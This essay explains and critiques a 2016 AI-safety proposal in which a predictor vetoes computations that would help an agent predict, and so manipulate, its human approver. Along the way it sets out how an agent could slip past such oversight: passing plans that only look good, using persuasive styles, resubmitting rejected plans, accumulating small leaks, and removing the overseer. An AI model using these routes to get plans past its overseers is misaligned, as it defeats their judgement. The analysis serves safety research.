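# Limiting what an AI agent can work out about its human approver, and why the limit costs usefulness

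## What was proposed, and what problem was it meant to solve?

In many schemes for using a capable AI system safely, the system (the agent) works out a plan, and a person (the approver) must read and accept it before anything happens. This safeguard is only as good as the approver's judgement, and an agent that knows enough about that judgement could get a plan accepted that should be rejected. Manipulation here means getting the approver to accept a plan by exploiting how they judge, whatever the plan's merit.

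In *Controlling the amount of logical information available to an agent* (February 2016), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen examined a direct remedy, which was to let the agent think without limit about everything except the approver. A separate program would check each computation the agent wanted to run and veto any whose result would help to predict the approver. Benson-Tilsen described both the scheme and its flaws in the post, and called the whole thing mostly "an interesting exercise in flaw finding". He found that the scheme could fail to keep the approver safe, and that it would stop the agent from doing useful work, since searching for a plan that a person would accept is already a way of learning about that person.

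The post is on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical research on making AI systems do what people intend. Its companion there, *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty* (2016), is signed TsviBT and dated 24 February 2016, and the forum's *Information Theory* page lists that companion under the author's full name. The two posts refer to each other, so they almost certainly came out together. That autumn, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2016) named "Tsvi" as a co-author of "Logical Induction", a paper on how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The paper is closely related to the 2016 scheme, which relies on a program that does something of this kind very well.

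### A cure, or something that passes for one

Benson-Tilsen's example is an agent whose job is to invent a cure for cancer. People would want it to design experiments and think abstractly, but not to steer its operators into accepting worthless output in place of a cure.

A plan to cure cancer could win approval without working, because the approver has to judge it from a document before the cure exists. Approval will depend on features of that document, such as a clear account of the mechanism or a trial design that looks careful. In an honest plan, these features accompany a treatment that works. An agent that knows which features decide approval can supply them without the treatment, and this may well be easier than finding a cure, because the document only has to persuade the approver. The agent needs no ill will to do this, since a search that ranks plans by their chance of approval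 would produce the same result.

So the aim is an agent that is, and remains, unable to exert much influence over certain parts of its surroundings, above all the approver, but can strongly influence other parts, such as the disease.

Either property alone is easy to achieve. Benson-Tilsen illustrated this with a mock definition of a perfectly safe agent: "Let A be a rock." A safety proposal therefore has to show more than that its agent can do no harm, because an agent that can do nothing at all also meets that standard.

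A less absurd version of the rock is an agent with very little computing power. It cannot build a detailed model of a person, but it cannot find a cure for cancer either, because a cap on total computation limits its reasoning on all subjects equally. Benson-Tilsen wanted a lopsided agent, with the full reasoning power of a superintelligence (a system far more capable than people) on medicine and next to none on its approver. This is possible only if some problems are hard to compute, worth solving, and not very informative about the approver, and he hoped such problems existed.

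### Why withholding data is not enough

The obvious way to stop an agent from learning about a person is to withhold data about them, giving the agent no recordings or files and as little conversation as possible. This limits empirical information, which is what an agent learns by observing the world. An example is how the approver answered last Tuesday, which the agent could not work out from first principles.

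An agent can also learn by computing, without observing anything new about the world. For example, most people are unsure whether 9,409 is a prime number until they try some divisions and find that it is 97 times 97. (The example is not Benson-Tilsen's.) Researchers use the term "logical uncertainty" for doubt about facts that are already fixed but that nobody has yet worked out.

An agent can partly learn a person's reactions through this second kind of learning, because a few observations may already contain most of what a reasoner with enough computing power needs. Benson-Tilsen illustrates this with AIXItl, an agent derived from AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes AIXI as an exchange in which the agent sends out an action and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. To predict what comes next,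 AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far and gives shorter programs more weight. AIXItl does the same but limits the programs' length and running time.

If AIXItl has a great deal of computing power and talks to a programmer, each line the programmer types eliminates the candidate programs that would have produced a different line. Benson-Tilsen expected that the agent would eventually be able to locate the programmer inside an accurate simulation of the universe, or would have some other predictor just as good. It could then manipulate the programmer by trying out sentences on the predictor and sending the one that works.

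This thought experiment, about a machine with computing power that nobody has, shows that limiting an agent's data is no guarantee by itself, because the agent can make up for missing observations by thinking. It leaves open how many lines of conversation or how much computation a real system would need. Data can also make up for limited computation. Benson-Tilsen judged that a simple machine-learning program with plenty of records of human behaviour could find manipulative tactics while computing very little, and without ever running anything that amounts to a detailed model of a person. He concluded that a workable scheme would have to count information from observation and information from computation together. The boundary between the two is not sharp, since an agent that watches the screen of a reliable computer learns the result of a computation by looking.

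An agent denied data about its approver might still reach a good model of them by thinking, so the 2016 scheme concentrates on restricting the thinking. It assumes that people are complicated and that modelling one well takes a lot of computation, so an agent that is not allowed to do that computation will not have the model.

Benson-Tilsen thought it hopeless to list forbidden computations, such as simulating people or running programs that predict opinions, because a programmer can rearrange almost any computation beyond recognition. If a rule forbids one piece of code or one data format, another can do the same job. In his most extreme example, a ban on simulated civilisations that build silicon computers would still allow simulated civilisations that build computers from another material.

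He returned to this difficulty six years later in *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem* (2022), which considers concepts inside a mind rather than programs. Punishing a mind for thinking about a subject, or removing the subject from it, would by default lead the mind to form a duplicate concept that serves some of the same purposes under another description. For example, a mind that is not allowed to use its concept of a coffee cup might still compute how to move an object of a certain shape and density, without ever connecting the result with coffee. The duplicate could be partial, encrypted, spread through other skills, or assembled only when needed.

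To get around this, the 2016 scheme ignores what a computation looks like and measures how much its result would help someone predict the approver. The hope was that a disguised model of the approver, if it was still useful, should improve such a prediction and so reveal itself. The 2022 post is more cautious, suggesting that a similar test might expose an obvious duplicate with the same structure as the original concept, but that partial or scattered duplicates would be harder to detect.

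### The toy model

To make the idea definite, Benson-Tilsen described a small system with five parts. Each has a letter.

The approver, H, is a person in a box who receives plans and accepts or rejects them. For example, H might accept only plans that clearly describe a cure for cancer. The model treats this person as a computation, a procedure that takes a plan as input and returns an answer, because the rest of the model works only with the results of computations. H could be a whole-brain emulation, a program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain, or a computationally intensive learning program that takes input from an actual person in the box. The only requirement is that any agent able to model the real person well can also predict H well. An agent that cannot predict H therefore does not have a good model of the person either, so keeping H hard to predict is enough.

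The agent, A, produces the plans. It is simple "in some sense", which the post doesn't specify, and most of its power comes from external computations that it gets permission to run. These may be very large, and may even include searches for better methods of computing, so that the agent can improve itself.

The results go into the knowledge base, K, a list of entries of the form "X = x", meaning that computation X gave the output x. By convention in *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty*, every computation comes with a stated running time and a finite description of its possible outputs, which excludes programs that never finish.

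The predictor, P, which the post calls the overseer, decides what the agent may run. It is a program that reads K and assigns probabilities to the results of computations. Benson-Tilsen assumed that P predicts at least as well as any program that is as simple as A or has resources as limited as A's. But P must be too weak to compute H, because if it could already compute every answer H would give, no new result could improve its predictions of H.

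The last element is the goal computation, G, which evaluates whether a plan has some chance of being good. An agent that can model G well can output a good plan. The agent is supposed to think about G instead of H.

Suppose, in a made-up medical example, that the agent asks to run X, a simulation of how a certain molecule binds to a protein found on tumour cells. The predictor already has an estimate of how H would respond to various plans given everything in K, written P(H | K), where the bar means "given". It compares this with P(H | K ∪ {X = x}), the estimate with the result of X added to K. Knowing how the molecule binds barely changes the estimate, so the predictor approves the request, and "X = x" goes into K, where the agent can use it from then on.

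Next the agent asks to simulate a tired oncologist working through a pile of proposals. Suppose the result would move P's estimate that H accepts a certain kind of plan from 50 to 95 per cent. That would reveal far too much about H, so the predictor vetoes the computation and K stays unchanged. The agent continues with the computations it is still allowed to run and eventually outputs a plan, which H accepts or rejects.

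The procedure has a small gap. As described, the system runs X only after the predictor has approved it, but the test refers to the actual output x, which nobody knows until X has run. Either part of the system must compute x in quarantine before the decision, or the predictor must judge X by all the outputs X might give. Benson-Tilsen listed both versions among the open choices and did not settle on one.

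The protection is supposed to come from the predictor being at least as good as the agent. If the contents of K were enough for the agent to model H, they would also be enough for the predictor, which would have stopped K from growing that far.

### What the model takes for granted

The largest assumption is G, a computation that recognises plans with a chance of being good. Somebody has to write it down, and Benson-Tilsen acknowledged that this hides most of the difficulty. A plan has to be readable by people and lead to something they value, and G is assumed to cover both requirements with no explanation of how. He doubted that writing G was quite as hard as the entire problem of building an AI system with the right goals. G requires less than a full account of what people want, because it only has to recognise that a plan might be good.

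Because the bar is low, many different plans will clear it, including some that only resemble real cures. Benson-Tilsen imagined asking for any plan that G approves from an oracle that can settle anything the standard axioms of mathematics can settle. He thought even that might be unsafe, since G leaves so much room for choice among plausible plans. The model therefore needs H as well as G, and it matters what the agent knows about H. If the agent could predict H, it could pick, from all the plans that pass G, one that H will wrongly accept. Without that ability, it would have no way to aim for one.

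He suspected that restricting the agent's knowledge was a worse approach than developing a better theory of decision-making, ways to give a system the values its makers intend, and ways to locate the things people care about within the system's own model of the world. At the top of the companion post, he similarly wrote that he did not think the idea worked as stated and that researchers should probably sidestep this kind of problem.

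The post also assumes a predictor, P, whose estimates are as good as those of any comparable program across a wide range of possible knowledge bases, even when the computation under review is itself a superintelligence. The post doesn't provide such a program. It assumes that a future theory of logical uncertainty will provide one, along with a measure of how informative one computation is about another.

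## What does it mean for a computation to give information about a person?

The 2016 scheme vetoes a computation if its result would reveal too much about the approver, so it needs a measure of how much a result reveals. The standard measure comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information. A fair coin landing heads carries one bit, and an outcome that was certain beforehand carries none.

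A program that involves no chance has only one possible output for a given input, so by Shannon's measure the output has probability 1 and carries zero bits for someone who knows both the program and the input. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned from the rules of the game and a learning algorithm, without any human games. Because the rules and the algorithm are both short to describe, AlphaZero learned almost nothing from its practice by Shannon's measure, even though it ended up playing better than any person.

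The toy model treats the approver, H, as a computation, so it has the same difficulty. By Shannon's measure, an agent that had H's code and a plan would already have all the information there is about H's answer. Simulating a tired oncologist could therefore add no information, and the predictor would have no grounds for a veto.

One common idea of information, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* calls "information-as-range", is that learning something narrows a range of possibilities. If the program is known, logic allows only one output even before the program runs. But running it can still narrow the range of outputs that the person at the keyboard cannot yet rule out. A useful measure of information has to refer to this range, and therefore to someone's limited ability to compute.

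### Uncertainty about settled facts

Logical uncertainty comes in degrees, like any other doubt. The Alignment Forum's *Logical Uncertainty* page uses the example of whether the googolth digit of pi is odd (a googol is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros). Someone who has to bet on this should give it a probability of 0.5.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow such a bet, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction*. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. That statement then follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so any statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A reasoner who obeys the laws must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating anything. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen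 and other colleagues call this the problem of logical omniscience, the assumption that an agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. They find this problem in almost all formal theories of intelligence.

If H is an emulation of a brain, whether H accepts a particular plan is already determined, like the digit of pi, but nobody knows the answer until somebody runs H or finds a shortcut.

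### What a result adds

Benson-Tilsen's companion post bases the measure on the shortcuts and extends the toy model's before-and-after comparison from H to any two computations, X and Y, whose results are not yet in K. The logical information that X gives about Y is the change from P(Y | K) to P(Y | K ∪ {X = x}).

X and Y can meet the definition even if they look different and share no code. In one of the post's examples, a detailed physical simulation of a room with a chair in it and a wire-frame model of the same chair are very different programs, but each helps to predict what the other does if somebody tips the chair by 60 degrees. Both programs can be fully deterministic, as long as the predictor is too weak to run them itself but good enough to use a reliable connection between them when there is one.

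"Change" is still vague, and the post lists several ways to measure it. In the cases below, the numbers are made up and Y is H's answer to one plan.

The first measure is the fall in entropy. Entropy is the average number of bits in the answer, calculated as the sum of p log₂ 1/p over the possible outcomes. For a yes-or-no answer, it is 1 bit when the estimated probability of yes is 0.5 and 0 bits when that probability is 0 or 1. If the new result moves the estimated probability that H accepts from 0.5 to 0.8, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.72, so X gave 0.28 bits of information.

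Entropy depends only on how uncertain a prediction is, not on which outcome it favours. If the predicted probability that H would accept was 90 per cent, and X lowers it to 10 per cent, the entropy is 0.47 bits both before and after. By this measure X gave no information, even though the prediction has reversed.

KL divergence (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler) avoids this by comparing the two estimates outcome by outcome. It multiplies each new probability by log₂ of its ratio to the old one, then adds up the results. The reversal from 0.9 to 0.1 gives 2.54 bits. Total variation, a simpler measure, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two estimates give to the same event. For a yes-or-no answer, this is how far the probability moved, here 0.8.

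The last measure on the list is the probability of the true outcome. If H would accept the plan, raising the probability of acceptance from 0.5 to 0.8 is a gain of 0.3. If H would reject it, the same change is a loss, because the probability of rejection falls from 0.5 to 0.2. This measure comes closest to what people mean by learning something, but calculating it requires the true answer. The predictor in the scheme must be too weak to compute H, so it could apply this measure only after H had answered.

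| Estimate that H accepts | Fall in entropy | KL divergence | Total variation | Probability of the truth, if H accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 → 0.8 | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits | 0.30 | up 0.30 |
| 0.9 → 0.1 | 0 | 2.54 bits | 0.80 | down 0.80 |
| 0.001 → 0.1 | −0.46 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.10 | up 0.10 |

In the last row, X raises the predicted chance that H approves a worthless plan from almost zero to one in ten. The prediction becomes less certain, so the entropy rises and X appears to have given negative information. This row scores well above the first on KL divergence but well below it on total variation. A limit stated in one measure will therefore permit computations that a similar limit in another forbids.

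H is a procedure that answers any plan, so an estimate of H has to cover many answers at once. Twenty plans already allow 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible lists of answers. All the measures work on lists, but a single total doesn't show how the information is spread across the answers. A result that settles one of twenty evenly balanced answers removes one bit of uncertainty, and a result that moves all twenty estimates from 0.5 to 0.63 removes very nearly the same amount. The first result is much more useful to an agent looking for one plan that is certain to be approved.

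The predictor may have to judge X before anyone knows what X will output, so we must also choose between measuring the expected change in the estimate and the worst-case change. Suppose the current estimate that H accepts is 0.5, and X will print 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 with probability 0.9. A 1 would raise the estimate to 0.95, and a 0 would lower it to 0.45. In total variation, these changes are 0.45 and 0.05. The worst-case change is therefore 0.45, while the expected change, the average weighted by probability, is 0.09. The post describes the expected change as what one could reasonably expect to learn about Y from X.

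Expected and worst-case change can be calculated without first running X. But X has only one real output, so the predictor has to assume at least one false output, which is as impossible as 17 being even. Benson-Tilsen saw no reason to expect sensible estimates from such assumptions. Given an impossible output from X, the predictor might infer that X is unrelated to Y.

### The XOR example

The post gives a small example where logical information and Shannon's information differ. X and Y are two difficult, unrelated computations that each output 0 or 1. A third computation, Z, runs both and outputs their "exclusive or", written X ⊕ Y, which is 1 if the outputs differ and 0 if they are the same. At the start, the predictor assigns probability 0.5 to each possible output of X, Y and Z.

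Now the predictor receives the result Y = 1. Its probability for X stays at 0.5, but Y helps with Z. Before, the predictor had two hard problems to solve, and progress on only one did not help. Even if it had become 80 per cent sure of X, an even chance on Y would have left its estimate for Z at 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. With Y known, Z depends only on X, so the predictor can use all the time it has for Z to guess X. If X is 1, then Z is 0, and the predictor's probability for Z = 0 might rise from 0.5 to 0.8. By the measures in the table's first row, Y has given 0.28 bits about Z.

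By Shannon's measure, Y gives no information about Z, whether X and Y are treated as fixed programs or as random. If they are fixed programs that an ideal reasoner knows, all three outputs are certain and there is nothing to learn. If they are independent tosses of a fair coin, Z is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 after Y comes up 1, depending on X. The entropy of Z is one bit both before and after, so Y carries no information about Z. For someone who already has Y, X then carries one bit. Shannon's theory doesn't measure the effort that a reasoner saves by having Y. Benson-Tilsen considered this difference an advantage of logical information, since having Y does help a reasoner with limited time.

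A computation can give information about the approver, H, without describing any person. Suppose that H accepts a trial design only if a long dosage calculation comes out below a safe limit and H also finds the document trustworthy. The calculation involves only pharmacology, but its result helps predict whether H will accept the design. It does this directly, and also by leaving the predictor more time to work out what H finds trustworthy.

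Given Y = 1, "Z is 0" and "X is 1" are the same claim, but the predictor in the example gives the first a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.5, a difference the post does not discuss. The difference comes from Benson-Tilsen's assumption that the predictor gets roughly twice as long for a question with twice as much code. The code of Z contains both programs, so the predictor has more time to work out X when the question is about Z than when it is about X. Some of the information in the example therefore depends on how the predictor divides its time between questions.

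### Stronger and weaker predictors

Whether a computation gives information about Y depends on the predictor. A predictor strong enough to compute Y already assigns probability 1 to the correct output. No further result can change that, so for that predictor every other computation is uninformative about Y, including an exact copy of Y. Benson-Tilsen wrote that the method relies "on ignorance to detect logical dependencies".

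A predictor can also be too weak to find a connection. In the chair example, suppose somebody uses a long and complicated program to pick out the part of the physical simulation that contains the chair. To use this data, the predictor must first work out that it represents a chair. Benson-Tilsen expected that answering the question about the chair from scratch would usually take less work. The predictor would then ignore the data, and the measured information would be close to zero even though the data contained the chair.

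Between these extremes, the same result can be more informative for one good predictor than for another, because they use it differently. He compared this with the choice of programming language in theories that prefer hypotheses with short programs. That choice affects which hypotheses count as short, but it matters little when there is plenty of data, and he had some hope that the same would be true of differences between predictors.

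A growing knowledge base makes the problem worse, because the predictor needs time to read it. Suppose computing H's answer to a plan takes a billion steps, and the predictor needs a thousand steps to read each entry in K. Once K has a million entries, the predictor must be allowed a billion steps to read them, which is also enough to compute H's answer. Its estimates of H would therefore improve as K grew, even if every entry were about protein folding. Benson-Tilsen called this a serious problem and suggested only that there might be a clever way to condense K beforehand.

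So the scheme needs a predictor whose strength stays within a certain range, and a theory of what makes its estimates good. Three later works each supply part of this.

### A market in unproved statements

*Logical Induction*, which Garrabrant and colleagues published about half a year after the two posts, covers both mathematical conjectures and statements about what a long computation will output.

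The construction works like a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50 per cent. Traders buy and sell at the posted prices while a slow process proves theorems. Each trader must be able to work out its trades in a reasonable time (polynomial in the number of the day). Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are not. For example, if the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents for ever, a trader who bought one share a day would make 50 cents on each share once the proof had appeared. Its gains would grow without limit, though it had risked only a fixed sum. A logical inductor is a market that none of these traders can exploit, and they give an algorithm that produces one.

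Many useful properties follow from this one condition. If the late digits of pi are hard to predict, a logical inductor eventually assigns a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that a given late digit is a 7. In the paper, "hard to predict" is relative to the reasoner, since the digits look random only to someone who lacks the means to compute them. If a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general, a logical inductor will learn to expect one of those three outputs on each new input, long before it could run the program on that input. It could learn to predict an approver with regular habits in the same way.

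The paper also defines the conditional probability needed for P(Y | K). The probability of one statement given another is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the second, capped at 1. Conditioning a logical inductor on an extra statement, such as "X = x", produces another logical inductor with all the same properties. This is close to what the 2016 scheme requires of its predictor, and the measures in the table would apply to the probabilities before and after conditioning.

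A logical inductor comes with no guarantee about any particular day. Its good properties hold in the long run or in the limit, and "Logical Induction" describes the algorithm as "ultimately impractical". One of the paper's theorems shows that if all of a logical inductor's probabilities on the 23rd day are set to zero, it is still a logical inductor. Conditional probabilities are capped for a similar reason. On day 17 the market might price a statement at 1 cent and the combination of that statement with another at 12 cents, which without the cap would make the probability of the second given the first 1,200 per cent. A predictor that guards a person has to be right about each request when it arrives, but a guarantee of this kind allows it to be wrong on any finite number of days.

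A logical inductor would also not behave quite like the predictor in the XOR example. It learns to make its prices respect logical relationships between statements. Over a long series of such cases, traders could profit from any lasting gap between "Z is 0" at 80 cents and "X is 1" at 50 cents when Y is known to be 1, so the gap would have to close. Learning Y would then help with Z only as far as the market could already predict X. (This follows from the paper's theorems, but the paper does not discuss the example.)

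### Information that a limited observer can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) adapts Shannon's theory to observers with limited computing power. Its example is encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Shannon's theory, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decipher them, but they are nearly worthless to anyone else.

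Xu and colleagues describe the observer by a set of prediction methods, V, that it is able to use. Each method f takes some side information x and returns probabilities for the outcome y, and the observer is always free to ignore the side information. The uncertainty that remains about Y, given X, is the lowest average surprise that any method in the set can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = the smallest value, over all f in V, of the average of log 1/f[x](y).

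The usable information from X to Y is the amount by which X reduces this uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Suppose an approver accepts half of all plans, and a file holds the approver's answers in encrypted form. If no method in V can decrypt the file, the uncertainty about each answer is one bit with or without it, so the usable information is zero. Decrypting the file raises the usable information to one bit per answer. Computation has therefore created usable information, although in Shannon's theory computation can't increase information. If V contains every possible method, the formula gives Shannon's measure.

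Usable information can also differ by direction. Some functions are easy to compute and, as cryptographers assume, very hard to reverse, so X may reveal a great deal about Y while Y reveals almost nothing about X. Two more recent papers refine the measure in ways that bring it closer to the 2016 definition. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a conditional version, which measures what one variable adds for an observer who already has another, as with K in the scheme. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version for single cases, which can be negative, as when a result misleads the observer. This version corresponds to the change in the log probability the observer gives to the true outcome. If a result moves the observer's probability that H will accept from 0.5 to 0.8, it is worth 0.68 bits if H in fact accepts and minus 1.32 bits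 if H rejects.

One can estimate usable information from samples, which is its main practical advantage over logical induction. Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the error, which typically halves when the number of samples quadruples. The bounds require that the set of methods V is not too rich.

The measure requires X and Y to be random variables, with many cases to average over, so it does not solve the opening puzzle for a single fixed computation. If Y always has the same output, a method with that output written into it predicts Y with certainty, and nothing can be informative about Y. To apply the measure to an approver, one would draw many plans from some source, record the approver's answers, and measure how much a set of computed results improves predictions of those answers on average. The figure would hold for plans from that source, but not necessarily for an unusual plan that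 an agent finds by searching.

### Separating pattern from noise

Some of what a limited observer cannot predict looks patternless to it, and some has a pattern it could learn. Finzi and colleagues propose a way to tell the two apart. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimises the program's length plus the average number of bits still needed to specify the data given the program. The length of that program is the data's "epiplexity" (short for epistemic complexity), the amount of structure that an observer with that much time can extract. The average number of bits still needed is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains noise.

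A pseudorandom generator shows how far this departs from Shannon. It is a short program that stretches a random seed into a much longer string that no efficient test can tell from true randomness. Nobody has proved that such programs exist, though cryptography relies on them. For example, a 128-bit seed might become a million bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is still 128 bits, because the seed determines everything. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an efficient observer, the time-bounded entropy is almost the full length of the output, while the epiplexity is close to a small constant. This means the output looks almost entirely random to that observer and gives it almost nothing to learn.

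Other programs create structure. The authors trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of two-state cells. A fixed rule updates each cell based on its own state and its neighbours' states. Given a random starting row of 64 cells, the model had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, the patterns were periodic and the model soon predicted them perfectly, so both quantities were low. Under rule 30, the model made no progress, and everything counted as noise. Rule 54 gave a mixture: the loss kept falling slowly during training, and epiplexity was high. The three programs are almost equally simple and take the same amount of computation to run.

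The paper is about choosing training data and does not consider approvers, but the distinction matters for them. An approver who decides on a whim is unpredictable and gives an agent little to exploit. If an approver has complicated but steady habits, their decisions are unpredictable at first but become more predictable over time, and a manipulative agent would want to learn those habits. A drop in entropy alone does not show whether an agent has learned a habit or just one stray answer.

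Epiplexity can also measure how much structure remains given a fixed string, such as the contents of K, which Shannon's theory cannot do. But it measures all the structure, whether or not it bears on the question of interest. It is estimated by training neural networks, and the quicker method typically gives a figure several times as large as the more rigorous one, although the two mostly rank data sets in the same order. A single yes-or-no answer is again too short for the measure to be useful, because a program that prints "accept" is as short as one that prints "reject", however long H takes to decide.

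A low conditional epiplexity could mean that the approver has few habits to learn, or that K already contains a program that reproduces them. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies epiplexity to markets, illustrates the second case with a deterministic simulator of financial crises. A risk model can learn a great deal from the simulator's output, because it has to discover the patterns for itself. If it also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the output given the code can drop sharply, since "run this code" is a very short program.

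## Why was the limit expected to protect the approver, and where does the argument fail?

Benson-Tilsen called his own case for the scheme vague and intuitive, but its structure is clear enough to set out in steps, using the letters of the toy model:

1. To find a plan that manipulates the approver, H, the agent, A, must be able to predict H well.
2. Whatever A can predict from the knowledge base, K, the predictor, P, can predict at least as well.
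3. The information limit keeps P's estimate of H vague, because P vetoes any result that would sharpen it too much.
4. Therefore A cannot find a plan that manipulates H.

If the three premises hold, A cannot use K to find a worthless plan that H is sure to accept. If A had found one, A could predict H's answer. P could predict it too, and would give acceptance a high probability, but the limit is meant to stop P's estimate from becoming that definite.

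Benson-Tilsen meant this to cover A's own thinking as well as the results in K. It also covers A's choice of what to run. If A has a good reason to expect a computation X to help it predict H, then P, which reasons at least as well from the same K, should see that reason and veto X.

### Judging a computation by what it reveals

The argument appealed to TsviBT because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a forbidden program. In the companion post, he imagined a search program that passes innocent-looking data through a long series of functions. Each function makes one small change and doesn't look like part of a search, but together they carry one out.

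Suppose a programmer splits the simulation of the tired oncologist into fifty such functions. If A can still use the output to predict which plans H will accept, P should be able to as well, and P's estimate will change. If the disguise is so thorough that P can learn nothing from the output, A should learn nothing from it either, because A is no better at prediction than P. So any disguise that hid a model of H from P would also make the model useless to A.

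Benson-Tilsen listed this among the scheme's interesting properties, and noted above the list that the properties do not actually hold.

### How little an agent needs to know

A fraudster who sends the same letter to a million people knows almost nothing about any of them. The fraud still works because a few of them will believe the letter, which is all the fraudster needs.

An agent with one approver has less room for failure, but it doesn't need a confident prediction either. Suppose an approver accepts one worthless plan in a thousand, and a certain style of writing raises this to one in ten. An agent that adopts the style makes its worthless plan a hundred times more likely to pass. It still doesn't predict acceptance well, because its best prediction is that the approver will reject the plan.

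In the toy model, A outputs a single plan. In practice, people would probably ask for another after a rejection. If each of twenty plans had an independent one-in-ten chance of passing, there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one passed. A would also learn something about how H judges from each rejection. It would learn this by observation, so P would have no request to veto.

A vague estimate also protects nobody by itself, which Benson-Tilsen does not discuss. P's estimate of H's yes-or-no answer is vaguest when it puts the probability of acceptance at 0.5. If that probability is right for a batch of worthless plans, H accepts half of them without any manipulation. A good approver reliably rejects worthless plans, so their answers on those plans are easy to predict. At best, the limit stops A from raising its chance of acceptance above what H's own judgement already gives it.

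In his summary of the scheme's main problems, Benson-Tilsen worried that manipulating people "to disastrous effect" may not take much thought, because the right data can replace most of the computation. A defender of the scheme could reply that a style of writing which works on H is a fact about H, so if A discovered it by running a computation, P should have noticed and vetoed the result. That reply is fair for tactics that A discovers under P's supervision, but it doesn't cover tactics that A already knew or harm that bypasses the approver. Arguments about information can't settle how far general tactics would get an agent, so that question needs experiments on persuasion.

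### A predictor that must judge stronger reasoners

Requiring P to predict at least as well as A is demanding, even though A is simple. Some of the computations that A requests could be superintelligences, so P has to stay reliable about the results of reasoners far more capable than itself, for every knowledge base that those results might produce.

Being able to see A's reasons protects P only partly here. A might request X in good faith, hoping for a faster way to simulate proteins, and X might turn out to be a capable agent with aims of its own. P would see no suspicious reason for the request because A had none. The argument doesn't cover what happens next, because it compares P with A and not with X. Benson-Tilsen listed this problem first and concluded that the protocol "isn't really safe at all".

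Making P stronger doesn't solve the problem, because the scheme relies on P being unable to compute H. So P must be able to judge a superintelligence's output but unable to work out whether one person will say yes or no. Benson-Tilsen stated these as separate requirements, but together they look close to contradictory, because foreseeing where a superintelligence's output will lead seems much harder than foreseeing one person's answer.

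Rice's theorem also limits what one program can establish about another. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the scheme, because each computation has a stated running time and anyone patient enough could wait for the output, but P has to decide about computations that are far too long for it to follow. TsviBT nevertheless hoped that the theorem might be "mostly false" in practice, meaning that a good predictor could work out most of what most programs do. But this hope is about typical programs, and P has to be right about the particular programs that A requests, which are not typical because a very capable reasoner has designed or selected them.

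A logical inductor, the closest thing to P that anyone has constructed, has the same weakness. Its protection from exploitation covers only traders that run within a certain time limit, and P would also have to deal with reasoners that exceed that limit.

The argument also assumes that P stays in place. Benson-Tilsen observed that the scheme gives A a strong incentive to get rid of P, because P blocks computations that A would find useful. A rule meant to keep A as ignorant of its own machinery as it is of H, by forbidding every computation that is informative about A, P and K taken together, would forbid everything, because each approved result goes into K and is therefore informative about K.

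### What the predictor already knew

The limit can keep P's estimate vague only if the estimate starts out vague. Benson-Tilsen noted that A may already know enough to model H well when the scheme starts. In that case P also knows enough, and its estimate is precise before A makes any requests.

P then becomes more permissive, because it reacts to falls in uncertainty about H, and the less uncertainty there is at the start, the less it can fall. Suppose P begins with a 97 per cent probability that H will accept any plan that cites a certain kind of trial. The entropy of that estimate is 0.19 bits, so no result can lower it by more than that. If the limit is a fall of 0.2 bits per request, P will never veto anything on this subject.

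The designers could add an absolute limit and refuse to start the agent if any estimate is too sharp. This would reveal the problem but would not remove what A knows. The limit would also need exceptions, because anyone can predict that H will reject a blank page. The agent in the toy model is simple and can start with an empty K, so a clean start is at least conceivable. But a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing already knows a great deal about what people find convincing when it starts.

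Small changes can also add up. The scheme compares each new result with P's current estimate, which already includes everything in K. Thirty results that each raise the probability of acceptance by 0.015 would take it from 0.5 to 0.95, yet each would pass a limit of 0.02. P would have to keep a running total from the first request to catch this, but the rule as Benson-Tilsen stated it does not require one.

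This problem is well known in data privacy. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes a medical database that includes a Mr X. Someone asks how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have the trait. Each count covers a large group and looks harmless, but the difference between them shows whether Mr X has the trait. The book also states the more general Fundamental Law of Information Recovery, that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy, whatever method protects the data. The parallel with K is loose, since K contains results of computations and not personal records. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a long list of accurate results would remain uninformative about someone whose decisions depend on many of the same facts.

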